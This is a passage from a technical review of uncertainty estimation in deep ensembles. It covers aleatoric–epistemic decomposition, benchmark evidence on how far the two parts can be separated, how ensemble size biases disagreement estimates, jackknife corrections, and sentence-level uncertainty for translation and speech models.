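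Their objection to the aleatoric part is harder to answer. The true noise is the entropy of the true probabilities, but the average entropy of the members depends on their current predictions. It can be too high or too low, and the ensemble's output doesn't show which. Requiring the two parts to sum to the total makes this worse. With no information about the data, a model should have maximum total and epistemic uncertainty. If both have the same maximum, subtraction leaves zero for the aleatoric part, however noisy the data are. Wimmer and colleagues argue that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the noise.

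They also object that mutual information changes when all the members' probabilities shift by the same amount, as with the common and the rare token above. Toure and Stephens defend this behaviour because it keeps disagreement about rare classes visible. Their position seems better when the rare class is the dangerous one, as in medical screening, but this behaviour also means that equal values of mutual information can correspond to very different spreads.

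Mutual information always rises when beliefs spread out around an unchanged average, as Wimmer and colleagues define spreading. The entropy of the average stays the same, while the average entropy falls because entropy is concave. For example, five members that all predict 0.58 have zero mutual information, and moving three of them to 0.9 and two to 0.1 raises it to 0.355 nats. Another of the formal objections is therefore mistaken. Wimmer and colleagues state, and Toure and Stephens repeat, that mutual information can fail to rise in this case.

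### Experiments with more data and more noise

Wimmer and colleagues then trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For comparison, they used a Laplace approximation, fitting a bell curve around the weights of a single trained network and drawing ten sets of weights from it.

As the training set grew from 1% to 100% of the available images, total and epistemic uncertainty fell, as they should. But the aleatoric estimate also started high and fell in three of the four combinations of method and data set, including both deep ensembles, so it included some epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic estimates were low even when the networks had very few training images and poor accuracy.

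In another experiment, they made the images blurrier, down to three by three pixels. The aleatoric estimate rose, but in most cases the epistemic estimate stayed low and almost flat while accuracy collapsed. They had expected the epistemic estimate to rise somewhat, because messier data make the boundaries between classes harder to learn. This is weaker evidence against the split, because other researchers treat a flat epistemic estimate under added noise as the correct result.

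The last test used networks trained to tell upright rectangles from flat ones. For near-squares, the uncertainty should have been mainly aleatoric, and the deep ensemble's behaved roughly as expected. Irregular polygons were absent from training, so the increase in uncertainty should have been epistemic, but both parts of the ensemble's uncertainty rose. The Laplace approximation put almost all of the increase into the epistemic part for the polygons, but also for the near-squares. Its total uncertainty for the polygons was about five times the ensemble's, so the training method affects the size of the estimates as well as the split.

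### How closely the two estimates move together

If the two parts measure different things, they should rank inputs differently. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) checked this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. They tested eighteen uncertainty methods on the image dataset ImageNet. Twelve of the methods, including a five-member deep ensemble, produce several predictions per image, so the entropy split applies to them. For all twelve, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

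The two kinds of uncertainty should be somewhat correlated. Ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet, so networks are trained on fewer of them, and both kinds of uncertainty should be higher for those images. To estimate the size of this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues took images that several people had labelled, used the people's disagreement as the true aleatoric uncertainty, and compared it with the networks' epistemic estimates. The correlation was at most 0.45, and they inferred that any correlation beyond that comes from the formula. The inference is reasonable, but the true correlation could be higher than 0.45, because random error in either quantity would lower the measured value.

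They also found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between an aleatoric estimate, the entropy of one ordinary network, and an epistemic estimate, the Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. A low correlation proves little by itself, since a random number would also correlate weakly with entropy, but the Mahalanobis distance was the best detector of corrupted images in the benchmark. However, its lead came from training on corruptions of the same severity and disappeared on stronger ones.

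Using a different method to estimate each kind of uncertainty doesn't guarantee separation either. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) deliberately did this, but the two estimates were still strongly correlated for most models. The rank correlation was 0.91 for a variational Bayesian network.

The true epistemic uncertainty was unknown in all of these studies. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) constructed data for which it can be calculated. They kept the inputs of 13 real tables, such as measurements of wines, and generated new target values from known random functions with known noise. Given a training set, they could then work out which functions remained plausible and how much these differed at any input. They varied the kind of function, the noise and the data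 coverage to create 312 regression tasks, and repeated each with ten seeds.

The variance split did much better here. The deep ensembles' two estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.42 between the true noise and the true spread of plausible functions. The researchers, including Mucsányi, who worked on both benchmarks, concluded that the problem is less severe than the earlier work suggested. A plausible reason is that a regression network has separate outputs for the mean and the variance, whereas in classification both estimates come from the same probabilities. The correlation between the estimates also depends on how the network represents its variance. It rose to 0.53 when Wizgall and colleagues replaced the usual two outputs with an alternative that other researchers had recommended for stable training.

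The new benchmark revealed a different weakness. Wizgall and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty should include the error of the predictor itself:

expected squared error = noise + spread of plausible functions + (distance of the prediction from their average)²

Suppose the noise variance is 4, the plausible functions have a variance of 2, and the ensemble's prediction is 3 away from their average. The epistemic uncertainty is then 2 + 3² = 11, but the members' disagreement can at best recover the 2. Five networks that are too simple for the task may all make the same error of 3 and agree closely. In the benchmark, the epistemic estimates of all 17 methods matched the spread of plausible functions better than the total that includes this squared error.

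### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, rejected correlation as a test. If noise and ignorance really occur together in a data set, accurate estimates of them must correlate. They also pointed out that it isn't enough for each estimate to rise with its own kind of uncertainty, because total uncertainty rises with both and would pass as an estimate of either. Each estimate must also stay still when only the other kind changes.

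Their test has two experiments. One retrains the networks on 1% to 100% of the data, which should change only the epistemic estimate. The other shuffles 0% to 100% of the training labels, which should change only the aleatoric estimate. In each experiment they correlate both estimates with the network's error rate. The ideal correlation is 1 for the estimate that should change and 0 for the other, and their score is the average distance of the four correlations from these ideal values.

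A deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet met three of the four conditions. Its disagreement had a correlation of 0.97 with error when the amount of data changed and only 0.015 when the label noise changed. Its average entropy, the aleatoric estimate, followed the label noise with a correlation of 0.999, but it also followed the amount of data, with an absolute correlation of 0.947. Only disagreement separated the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly, which fits the argument that the noise estimate depends on what the members have learned.

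On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimates of de Jong and colleagues rose as the training set grew, while those of Wimmer and colleagues fell. Training length probably explains part of the difference. De Jong and colleagues made proportionally more passes over smaller training sets, so networks trained on 1% of the images processed each image a hundred times as often as those trained on all of them. Networks trained this long can memorize their examples and become overconfident, which lowers the entropy of their predictions. If this explanation is right, the aleatoric estimate partly reflects how long the networks were trained.

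De Jong and colleagues' only sequence data were brain signals from a study of brain-computer interfaces. The deep ensemble of ten networks scored 0.53 on these data, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.42 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on pictures of clothing. They attribute the worse score to noisy signals, unreliable labels and little data, all of which are common in physiological recordings.

Starting from a shared pretrained network made separation much worse. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10. The copies disagreed very little, and each estimate's correlation with the wrong kind of uncertainty was above 0.9. The networks in the ImageNet benchmark of Mucsányi and colleagues were also pretrained, which may account for part of their result. De Jong and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 networks in that benchmark were trained from scratch.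 If so, pretraining can't account for the whole result, because the correlations for those networks were even higher. Text models may have the same problem, since people usually fine-tune a pretrained model instead of training several from scratch.

These tests use averages over whole data sets, so they don't show that the split is right for any single input. Correlation also ignores the size of a change, so an aleatoric estimate that changes by 1% as the data set grows can have the same correlation as one that doubles.

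### Alternative measures

Variance and entropy are not the only measures that can be split this way, because any proper scoring rule defines a split. The aleatoric part is the average penalty that remains when one reports the true probabilities, and the epistemic part is the extra penalty for reporting something else. Under NLL, the two parts are entropy and the KL divergence, while squared error leads to variance. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) proposes choosing the rule to suit the prediction task, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) extends the idea to numerical forecasts. The regression paper's options include the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome and has the same units as the forecast.

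This approach agrees with *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, which argues that one should start with the decision to be made and the consequences of getting it wrong. For example, a hospital whose loss is proportional to the number of missing beds has little reason to measure its uncertainty by variance, which is in squared beds. But a new formula doesn't by itself make the two parts independent. Mucsányi and colleagues also tested a split from this wider family and found that its parts were about as correlated as those of the entropy split.

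Other measures compare the members with each other instead of with their average. Gillis and Trappenberg review several, including the average KL divergence over all pairs of members. For three members at 0.9 and two at 0.1, averaging over all 25 ordered pairs (including each member with itself) gives 0.84 nats, compared with a mutual information of 0.355. The pairwise value can grow without limit as members become certain of contradictory answers, whereas mutual information for two classes cannot exceed 0.693 nats. This sensitivity was a disadvantage in the ImageNet test by de Jong and colleagues, where the pairwise measure had a correlation of 0.69 with error when only the label noise changed, compared with 0.015 for mutual information.

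Toure and Stephens use their approximation to split the disagreement between predictions into a contribution from each class, equal to half the variance of that class's predicted probability divided by its mean. They tested this on 39,970 photographs of the retina, where a program must decide which cases of diabetic eye disease to pass to a doctor. Deferring cases according to the contribution of the severe grades reduced a summary measure of missed severe cases by 34.7% compared with ordinary mutual information, and by 56.2% compared with variance. The predictions came from 30 samples of a single Bayesian network, so the size of the gain may differ for five separately trained networks. The approximation becomes unreliable when one member gives a rare class a much higher probability than the other members do, and Toure and Stephens provide a check for this based on how skewed the probabilities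 are.

### Judging each estimate by its task

A more practical response to these disputes is to check whether each estimate is useful for its intended task. Disagreement between the models should help detect unfamiliar inputs, and average entropy should predict where human labellers disagree. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) measures how well the two estimates are separated by testing whether the one that theory recommends for a task beats the other on it.

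In a toy example from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained five classifiers on points along a line, with two regions where the classes overlapped and a gap in the middle without data. The entropy of the pooled prediction was high in both the overlaps and the gap. Mutual information, which measures disagreement among the classifiers, was high only in the gap, so it distinguished missing data from class overlap, as theory predicts.

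On real images the advantage nearly vanished. Mukhoti and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and used each measure to pick out images from other collections. The scores are AUROCs, for which 50% is chance level:

| Unfamiliar images | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 other classes) | 92.1% | 91.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 90.1% | 90.9% |

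Mukhoti and colleagues attribute such results to the benchmarks. CIFAR-10 contains few ambiguous images, so almost any uncertain prediction indicates an unfamiliar image, and mutual information has little noise to filter out. Ambiguous continuations are common throughout text, so disagreement between ensemble members should be more useful there.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs well doesn't prove that a method's epistemic estimates are accurate. Wizgall and colleagues trained their 17 methods on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to pick out red ones. Most red wines have measurements far from those of white wines, and the deep ensemble came sixth with an AUROC of 0.968. A simple distance from the training data scored 0.982. When they kept only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, the ensemble came first, but its AUROC was only 0.666. The two methods that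 had best matched the true epistemic uncertainty scored 0.547 and 0.534, barely better than chance. The ensemble's disagreement detected unusual combinations of measurements that those two methods missed, even though it was a less accurate estimate of epistemic uncertainty on white wines.

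## Five members against ten or fifty

Whether five networks are enough can depend on what the ensemble is used for. Adding more may improve the prediction, bring the estimate of epistemic uncertainty closer to its correct level, or make the ranking of inputs by that estimate more stable, but these improve at different rates as the ensemble grows. The best-known evidence that five members are enough concerns only the prediction.

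### What extra members add to the prediction

Suppose networks trained from all possible seeds give predictions with variance s² for some input. The average of M such networks has variance s²/M, so its expected squared error is that of an unlimited ensemble plus s²/M. For a single network, this excess is s². Averaging five networks removes 80% of it, ten removes 90% and fifty removes 98%.

Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, derived a similar rule for NLL. If the members' probabilities for the correct answer have mean μ and variance σ², then

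expected NLL of M members ≈ −ln μ + σ² / (2μ²M)

The first term is the NLL of an unlimited ensemble, and the second is the extra NLL from using a finite number of members. If the members' probabilities for the correct answer have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the second term is 0.011 for five members, 0.006 for ten and 0.001 for fifty. It is larger when those probabilities are low and variable. With a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 0.025 for five members.

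They tested the rule on image classifiers, training at least 64 copies of one design and at least 12 of a larger one. The NLL followed a smooth curve from the first member onwards, though it fell slightly more slowly than the rule predicts. Such a curve can be used to estimate how much adding networks to a five-member ensemble would help. If five networks average an NLL of 0.30 individually and reach 0.22 as an ensemble, the rule puts the limit at 0.20, so ten networks would reach about 0.21 and fifty about 0.202.

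Lobacheva and colleagues made forecasts of this kind from six trained networks, with errors one to two orders of magnitude smaller than the NLL. Forecasts this accurate can show whether a large gain remains, but in the example above, a 10% error would exceed the entire difference between ten members and fifty.

Adding members can also make the NLL worse if the ensemble has been recalibrated. Recalibration often means flattening or sharpening a classifier's probabilities with a constant called the temperature. When Lobacheva and colleagues applied a fixed temperature to the pooled probabilities, the NLL sometimes rose with the number of members. Pooling already flattens the probabilities, so a temperature that suits three networks may be too high for thirty. Anyone who enlarges an ensemble should therefore refit the temperature.

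The usual reference for five members is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a benchmark by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). Most of its experiments used ten networks, but a separate test on CIFAR-10 used up to 50 on increasingly blurred images. It measured the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Larger ensembles kept improving, but five networks gave most of the gain. This is expected, because the 1/M rule holds exactly, on average, for squared errors. The test did not measure whether five networks estimate their own disagreement well.

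Petiton, Grigis and colleagues (2026), in *How and Why Does Deep Ensemble Coupled with Transfer Learning Increase Performance*, report that performance plateaus at ten members. They trained 90 networks from random weights to distinguish brain scans of people with schizophrenia from those of healthy people, and drew 100,000 random groups of each size from the 90. The average AUROC was 72.5% for one network, 74.2% for ten and 74.3% for forty. For bipolar disorder, AUROC was 3.4 points higher with ten networks than with one, and 3.9 points higher with forty.

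Scores also varied less between larger groups. For schizophrenia, the standard deviation of the score fell from 2.1 points for single networks to 0.8 for groups of ten and 0.4 for groups of forty. However, these figures reflect only the variation from the choice of networks. Because the test set had only 133 people, the AUROC is also uncertain by roughly four points, so the exact position of the plateau may not carry over to other patients.

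### Disagreement is too low on average

The variance of the members' means, as usually computed, underestimates the spread over all possible seeds. It measures each member's distance from the members' own average, which lies closer to them than the true centre does. The average of M members misses the true centre by a squared distance of s²/M on average, and the measured spread is too small by exactly that amount:

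expected variance of the means = s² − s²/M = s² (M − 1)/M

The variance computed from an ensemble of five is therefore 80% of the true variance on average, rising to 90% for ten members and 98% for fifty. Multiplying by M/(M − 1), which is the same as dividing the sum of squares by M − 1 instead of M, removes the bias. In the earlier example of a small ward, the correction raises the variance of the five forecasts from 2 to 2.5. The variance of 2 describes the mixture of these five forecasts, while 2.5 estimates the variance across all the networks that other seeds could have produced.

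Mutual information has a similar bias. When the members differ little, it behaves much like a variance, so it should shrink by about the same factor. Jain and Bates proved a version of this relation for large training sets. However much the members differ, the expected shortfall equals the average KL divergence of the M-member ensemble's pooled prediction from that of an infinite ensemble.

Wimmer and colleagues provide a direct check in the supplement to their paper. They took the ten networks from each of their image experiments and recomputed epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for every possible group of five. The table gives averages over the test images, and the last column compares the two disagreements.

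| Data | Aleatoric, 5 members | Aleatoric, 10 members | Disagreement, 5 members | Disagreement, 10 members | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all training images | 0.0480 | 0.0482 | 0.0585 | 0.0706 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of training images | 0.1545 | 0.1551 | 0.1281 | 0.1521 | 84% |
| MNIST, all training images | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 83% |
| MNIST, images at 5% resolution | 0.7585 | 0.7615 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 89% |

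Going from ten members to five barely changes the aleatoric part, because averaging fewer entropies doesn't systematically raise or lower the result. Disagreement falls by 11% to 17%. If it were a variance, five members would give 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of the ten-member value. Only the very blurred digits match that ratio, and on them the networks were unsure and made similar predictions. On the other data, the networks were more confident and disagreement fell further.

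Small ensembles underestimate disagreement on average when a small share of networks confidently predict a different class. Suppose that 98% of all possible seeds give a network that is certain of one class, and 2% give a network that is certain of another. The true disagreement is 0.098 nats. With five members, there is a 90% chance that none predicts the rarer class, and the measured disagreement is then zero. If one member does, the measured disagreement is 0.500 nats. The average over many five-member ensembles is 0.049 nats, half the true value. With ten members, the average is 64% of the true value. Wimmer and colleagues expected small ensembles to miss unusual predictions like these, and the epistemic estimate to suffer most.

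They described their results as quite robust to the number of members, which is fair for their purpose because the curves kept their shape. The level matters more when reporting the share of uncertainty that is epistemic. On the full CIFAR-10 data, that share is 55% with five networks and 59% with ten, although the networks and images are the same. Comparisons of this share between ensembles therefore need either equal numbers of members or a correction for the difference.

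Ensemble size can also distort experiments on the sources of uncertainty. Jain and Bates estimated the part due to training data from averages of 25 networks. By the 1/M rule, each average should still contain about 1/25 of the part due to seeds. On CIFAR-10, their ratio of the data part to the seed part was 0.11, of which about 0.04 therefore probably comes from seeds. With five networks per training set, seeds would have contributed about 0.2, more than the effect they were trying to measure.

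Even an ensemble with unlimited members would miss the data variance in the formula by Huang and colleagues and any error its members share. These omissions can matter far more than the number of members. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports results for independently trained networks that predict a robot's motion step by step, with the standard deviation calculated from their disagreement. At 100 steps ahead, one-standard-deviation intervals contained the true value 15% of the time instead of 68%, and the standard deviation was too small by a factor of 5.2. For a five-member ensemble, the M/(M − 1) correction raises the standard deviation by a factor of only 1.12.

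### The estimate for a single input

Even a correction that is right on average leaves a lot of noise in each estimate. A variance computed from five numbers depends heavily on which five came up. If the predictions for one input follow a bell curve over seeds, the variance estimate has a relative standard deviation of

√(2/(M − 1))

The last column below gives the range that contains the middle 90% of corrected estimates, as multiples of the true variance.

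| Members | Average before correction | Relative standard deviation | Middle 90% after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% of the true variance | 71% | 0.18 to 2.37 |
| 10 | 90% | 47% | 0.37 to 1.88 |
| 50 | 98% | 20% | 0.69 to 1.35 |

The noise is a bigger problem than the bias. Two five-member ensembles trained the same way on the same data can easily give variances that differ by a factor of five for the same input. Halving the noise takes about four times as many members. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, notes the same instability in ensembles small enough to be practical. When dissent is rare, most ensembles give a variance of zero and a few give a large one, so the relative noise is greater than the table shows.

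The effect of ensemble size is clearest when a program compares the estimate with a fixed threshold. Suppose a hospital's program sends a forecast to a human whenever the corrected epistemic variance exceeds 2. Ordinary days have a true variance of 1 and unusual days a true variance of 4. With five networks, the program would flag 9% of ordinary days and miss 26% of unusual ones. With ten, it would flag 4% and miss 12%.

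Averages over a test set look much steadier because errors on different images partly cancel. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Wimmer and colleagues, the average disagreement over the test images had a standard deviation of 0.0078 between groups of five networks, or 13% of its value. The errors don't cancel completely because the same five networks predict every image, so one unusual network affects the results for many images. The groups also overlapped, so separately trained ensembles would vary by more than 13%.

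A steady average is useful for comparing two training methods, but it doesn't make the estimate for any one image more accurate. If the disagreement is a fifth of what it should be on one patient's scan and twice what it should be on another's, the average may be about right even though neither patient's estimate is usable. Averaging also doesn't remove the downward bias, because it has the same sign for every input.

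### Values that a small ensemble cannot produce

The mutual information of an ensemble with M members cannot exceed ln M, which is 1.61 nats for five members, 2.30 for ten and 3.91 for fifty. An ensemble reaches this limit when each member assigns all its probability to a different answer. The limit is irrelevant with two classes, where mutual information cannot exceed ln 2 anyway, but it can matter when predicting tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows an entropy of up to 10.8 nats, but five language models that each put all their probability on a different next token have a mutual information of only 1.61 nats. That value is the same whether a sixth and seventh model would agree with one of the five or predict other tokens.

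Wimmer and colleagues found conflict this strong when they trained on only 1% of MNIST. The ten networks from their Laplace approximation made almost certain predictions that contradicted each other. Using five networks instead of ten lowered the disagreement by 24%, a larger drop than in any of the deep ensembles.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, showed that some pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values cannot occur in a finite ensemble, whatever its members predict.

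Five networks that are all certain have an aleatoric part of zero. With two classes they can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and the disagreement is then 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats. No value in between is possible while all five remain certain. To produce a disagreement of 0.1, say, at least one network must be unsure, and its own entropy then counts as aleatoric. One unsure network among five can add at most

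ln 2 / 5 = 0.139 nats

to the aleatoric part. In general, the impossible pairs all have an aleatoric part below ln 2/M, which is 0.139 nats for five members, 0.069 for ten and 0.014 for fifty. Christensen and colleagues proved where the boundary lies for two classes. For more classes it remains a conjecture, although their simulations and trained networks agree with it.

Suppose four networks are certain of the first class and the fifth gives the second class a probability of 0.1. The pooled probability of the second class is 0.02, and the total uncertainty is 0.098 nats, of which 0.065 is aleatoric and 0.033 is epistemic, meaning it comes from disagreement between the networks. No other set of five predictions with this total has a larger epistemic share. If 2% of the networks in an unlimited ensemble are certain of the second class and the rest are certain of the first, the total uncertainty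 is the same but all of it is epistemic, which a five-member ensemble cannot represent.

With two classes and five members, the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part whenever total uncertainty is below about 0.26 nats. With ten members, this threshold falls to about 0.10 nats. A low epistemic share on a confident prediction may therefore reflect the number of networks more than what they have learned. This could often happen in text, where many tokens, such as the last part of a common word, are almost certain.

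Christensen and colleagues use this to partly explain why epistemic uncertainty seems to disappear as networks grow. They trained image classifiers with between 4 and 41 million weights on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and the epistemic share fell with size, to about 20% for the largest. Larger networks make more confident predictions, so more of their predictions fall in the range where the arithmetic forces the share down. The researchers don't claim this is the only cause, and larger networks may also really agree more with each other.

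In the experiments, adding members raised the epistemic share of the uncertainty and made both the epistemic and aleatoric parts better at detecting images from classes left out of training. It did not clearly make the two parts differ more in what they detected, so a larger ensemble removes the gaps but does not settle the wider dispute about splitting uncertainty into these parts.

### Correcting mutual information

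No constant factor corrects mutual information in every case, because KL divergence doesn't behave like a squared distance. Christensen and colleagues instead use the jackknife, a method from the 1950s that estimates the bias by leaving out one member at a time. For M members,

corrected disagreement = M × D − (M − 1) × D₋

where D is the disagreement among all the members and D₋ is the average disagreement over the M groups that leave one out. If the bias is −c/M, the first term contains −c and the second adds c back, so they cancel. The calculation needs no further runs of the networks, only their existing predictions.

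In the earlier example, three members give a class a probability of 0.9 and two give it 0.1, and the disagreement is 0.355 nats. Leaving out one of the majority gives 0.368, and leaving out one of the minority gives 0.286, for an average of 0.335 over the five groups. The corrected value is 5 × 0.355 − 4 × 0.335, or about 0.435 nats. Multiplying the original disagreement by the variance factor of 5/4 gives 0.444, which is close to this.

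Adding the aleatoric part of 0.325 gives a corrected total of 0.760 nats, which is above the maximum possible entropy of 0.693 for two classes. The jackknife corrects the average over many ensembles, but it can give an impossible value for a single one. Christensen and colleagues also warn that it may leave some bias when there are few members and their predictions are close to 0 or 1. Dividing the corrected disagreement by the corrected total also gives a biased estimate of the epistemic share.

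In the example of rare dissent, the correction raises the average from 50% to 69% of the true disagreement. The whole increase comes from the ensembles that include a dissenter, where the estimate rises from 0.500 to 0.703 nats, although the true value is 0.098. The estimate remains zero for the other 90% of ensembles, because a formula applied to five identical predictions cannot show whether a sixth network would have predicted something different.

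The jackknife works fairly well on average over many images. Christensen and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the corrected disagreement stayed mostly flat as they added members, whereas the uncorrected value kept rising. But when an ensemble had fewer members than classes, the ln M ceiling still kept the estimate too low. The correction is therefore most useful for comparing average disagreement between ensembles of different sizes.

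### How stable the ranking is

Many applications need only the order of the estimates. A clinic that can review 50 cases a day needs to find the 50 most uncertain ones, and it doesn't matter if every variance is 20% too low. Multiplying them all by 5/4 corrects this bias without changing the order, but noise in the estimates can still change which cases are chosen.

How often an ensemble misorders two inputs depends on how much their true variances differ. If one input has twice the true variance of another, and the errors in the two estimates are independent, five members put them in the right order 74% of the time, ten members 84% and fifty about 99%. With five members, the order is right 90% of the time when one variance is four times the other, and 98% when it is ten times. Five members can separate the most uncertain inputs from the least uncertain ones, but often misorder inputs with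 similar variances.

Uncertainty estimates often span a very wide range. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler, 2026) compared several uncertainty methods on DNA, RNA and single-cell data. Most of the standard deviations were below 0.01, but a few reached 0.4. With a range this wide, even a twofold error in an input's estimate changes its uncertainty ranking only slightly.

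They tested the ranking on networks that predict which proteins bind to a stretch of RNA. Each ensemble had ten members, and its uncertainty was the standard deviation of the members' probabilities for the predicted protein. They then ranked the same sequences using fewer members and compared the orders with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of sequences keeps its order and 0 if half of the pairs do.

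| Members used | Average tau with the ten-member ranking | Lowest tau |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

A tau of 0.90 means that 95% of the pairs keep their order. This is good evidence that five members are enough for a rough ranking of such sequences, but it overstates the stability somewhat because the five networks are also half of the ten. Even if every sequence had the same true variance, and the ranking were therefore pure chance, this overlap would produce a correlation of about two thirds between the five-member and ten-member variances. Comparing two ensembles of five with no shared members would be a stricter test. Agreement between five and ten members also doesn't show that the ten-member ranking is correct.

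Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, judged the ranking by how quickly the accuracy of the remaining answers rose as they discarded the most uncertain ones first. Their networks answered multiple-choice questions about medical research with an accuracy of 71%. They estimated epistemic uncertainty with one ensemble, trained on the correct answers. For aleatoric uncertainty, they fine-tuned a second ensemble on the votes of human experts, whose disagreement indicates how ambiguous a question is.

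For the epistemic part, four members did about as well as ten, but the second ensemble kept improving up to ten. Two ensembles of four members each beat a single ensemble of ten that estimated both parts without the experts' votes, so on this task the votes helped more than extra members.

The early plateau may partly reflect how little the epistemic estimate contributed. Ranking answers by the variance between networks came only 4.8% closer to a perfect ranking than ranking them by one network's confidence, so making the variance estimate less noisy could not help much. The training set also had only 450 questions, which makes small differences between ensemble sizes hard to detect.

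Five is also a poor default for methods whose members share most of their weights. A *shallow* ensemble is one network with many output layers, so adding members takes little computation. In tests on models that predict the energies of atomic structures, *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) found that the uncertainty scores, averaged over three training runs, settled at 32 members. On one of the five data sets, for the crystal barium titanate, individual runs were occasionally miscalibrated even with 64 members.

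## From single tokens to whole sentences

An ensemble that translates a sentence makes dozens of predictions in a row, but the user usually wants one estimate of uncertainty for the whole translation. The entropy split can be applied to complete sentences instead of tokens or classes, but nobody can compute it exactly because it sums over every possible sentence. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) worked out approximations for ensembles and tested them on translation and speech recognition.

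### Too many sentences to sum over

Their translation systems have a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens, which allows 40,000²⁰, or roughly 10⁹², different outputs of 20 tokens. Each one would need a separate run through the networks. Without a limit on length, the number of outputs is infinite. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the same obstacle for the KL divergence between two language models, and notes that the exact calculation is hard even for some models much simpler than neural networks.

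An autoregressive model does give the probability of any one sentence, as a product over its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

The input x is, for example, an English sentence, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the output tokens. Token-level uncertainty is uncertainty about the next token when the tokens so far, called the context, are fixed. The usual formulas apply to the probabilities of that next token. Sequence-level uncertainty is uncertainty about which complete sentence the model will produce.

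The chain rule of entropy connects the two levels:

H(sentence) = sum over steps of the average H(next token | context)

The entropy at each step is averaged over all contexts, weighted by their probability. Suppose a model writes two tokens, and at both steps gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1. Each step has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the two-token output has 0.650. If the second token were instead certain after A and a coin toss after B, the total would be 0.325 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.394 nats. Real sentences have far too many contexts to list, but one can sample some of them.

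### Two ways to average

Suppose three of five members give A a probability of 0.9 at both steps and the other two give it 0.1. One can average the members' probabilities at each token and multiply the averages, or multiply first and then average the probabilities of whole sentences. The results are quite different:

| Output | Averaged at each token | Averaged over whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
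| AA | 0.336 | 0.49 |
| AB | 0.244 | 0.09 |
| BA | 0.244 | 0.09 |
| BB | 0.176 | 0.33 |

Averaging over whole sentences is equivalent to sampling each sentence from one randomly chosen member, whereas averaging at each token allows the member to change at every step. Token-level averaging therefore gives the mixed outputs AB and BA a probability of 0.244 each, although every member gives each of them 0.09.

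The sentence average is also a token average with changing weights. Each member's weight is proportional to the probability it gave to the preceding tokens. Once the output begins with A, the three members that favoured A hold 93% of the weight, and the probability of a second A is 0.845 instead of 0.58. Over a long sentence, the weight tends to concentrate on the members that gave the earlier tokens the highest probabilities.

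The choice also changes the measured disagreement. Mutual information is 0.355 nats for each token taken alone, so token averaging gives 0.710 nats for the pair. Sentence averaging gives 0.499 nats, because the first token already partly reveals which kind of member generated it and the second adds only 0.143. Under sentence averaging, the five-member limit of 1.61 nats applies to the entire sentence, so a 30-token sentence can average at most 0.054 nats per token.

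Only the sentence average matches the definition of mutual information between a member and a complete output. To see which average predicts better, Malinin and Gales trained ten large English-to-German translation networks from different seeds on 4.5 million sentence pairs, and ten more for English to French on 40.8 million. They also trained six speech recognizers on 960 hours of audiobooks from the LibriSpeech collection, each of which took eight days on eight GPUs. All these ensembles had more than five members.

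They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, on a scale up to 100. For speech they used the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript.

| Model | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Word error rate, clear speech | Word error rate, harder speech |
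|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, on average | 28.8 | 45.4 | 5.6% | 14.7% |
| Ensemble, averaged at each token | 30.1 | 46.5 | 4.2% | 11.3% |
| Ensemble, averaged over whole sentences | 29.9 | 46.3 | 4.5% | 12.6% |

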